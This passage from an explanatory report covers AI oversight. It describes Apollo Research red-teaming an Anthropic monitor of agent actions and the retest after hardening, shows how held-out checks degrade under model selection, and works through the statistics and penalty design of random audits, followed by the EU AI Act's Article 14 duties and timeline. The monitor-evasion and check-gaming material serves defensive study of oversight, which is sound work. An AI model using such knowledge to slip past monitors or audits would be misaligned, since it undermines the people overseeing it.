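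Anthropic used a similar safeguard for its automated check on agents' actions. Apollo Research attacked the check and shared some of the attacks that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo retested it on attacks it had never shared. The check now caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. This tested a screening model, so it supports the general method but doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on human approval.

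A held-out check can become less reliable as it is used to choose between models. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the check, it is selecting for performance on that check even though no training step used it. The check must also fail in different ways from the training signal. A fresh group of hurried raters would not help, because they probably share the first group's shortcuts. A check should stay useful longer if it is hard to pass without doing good work.

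### Random audits in depth

The other method is to draw a random sample of outputs and examine each one as fully as possible, without a time limit. This gives an estimate of how often hurried approvals were wrong. The sample has to be random because flagged sessions, such as those Anthropic compared, can't show how common harm is in ordinary sessions or reveal harm that the flagging missed.

If the true rate of false approval is *p*, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one case is

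$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If errors occur at a rate of 1%, it takes 299 random audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those audits would take about 250 hours at 50 minutes each, the median for OpenAI's contractors reviewing code by hand. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 audits. Random audits therefore work well for measuring common errors but are a poor defence against rare disasters. An organisation can partly compensate by auditing a larger share of risky actions, such as deletions, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

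Audits can also enter the training signal. Suppose a wrong answer with a convincing source earns 1 point if nobody audits it and loses *P* points if an audit exposes it, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a share *a* of answers gets an audit, the wrong answer earns less on average than the admission when

$$P > \frac{1 - a}{a}$$

If 2% of answers are audited, the penalty must exceed 49 points. This calculation assumes that an audit always finds the error, and a penalty this large and rare could make training erratic. Audits that affect training are also no longer an independent measurement, so the developer needs a separate sample that never affects training. The case made here for both uses of audits is statistical, and it can't establish how well audits preserve a cue's validity in practice.

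### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026).

The people assigned to oversight must be in a position, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

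- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

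These duties don't apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards that companies could follow to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

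Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may handle and no minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could teach its reviewers about automation bias and still send them 300 prompts a day. Awareness alone seems to offer little protection, since Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers despite a warning that some were wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, which could support stricter demands such as testing reviewers with planted errors, but it doesn't specify them.
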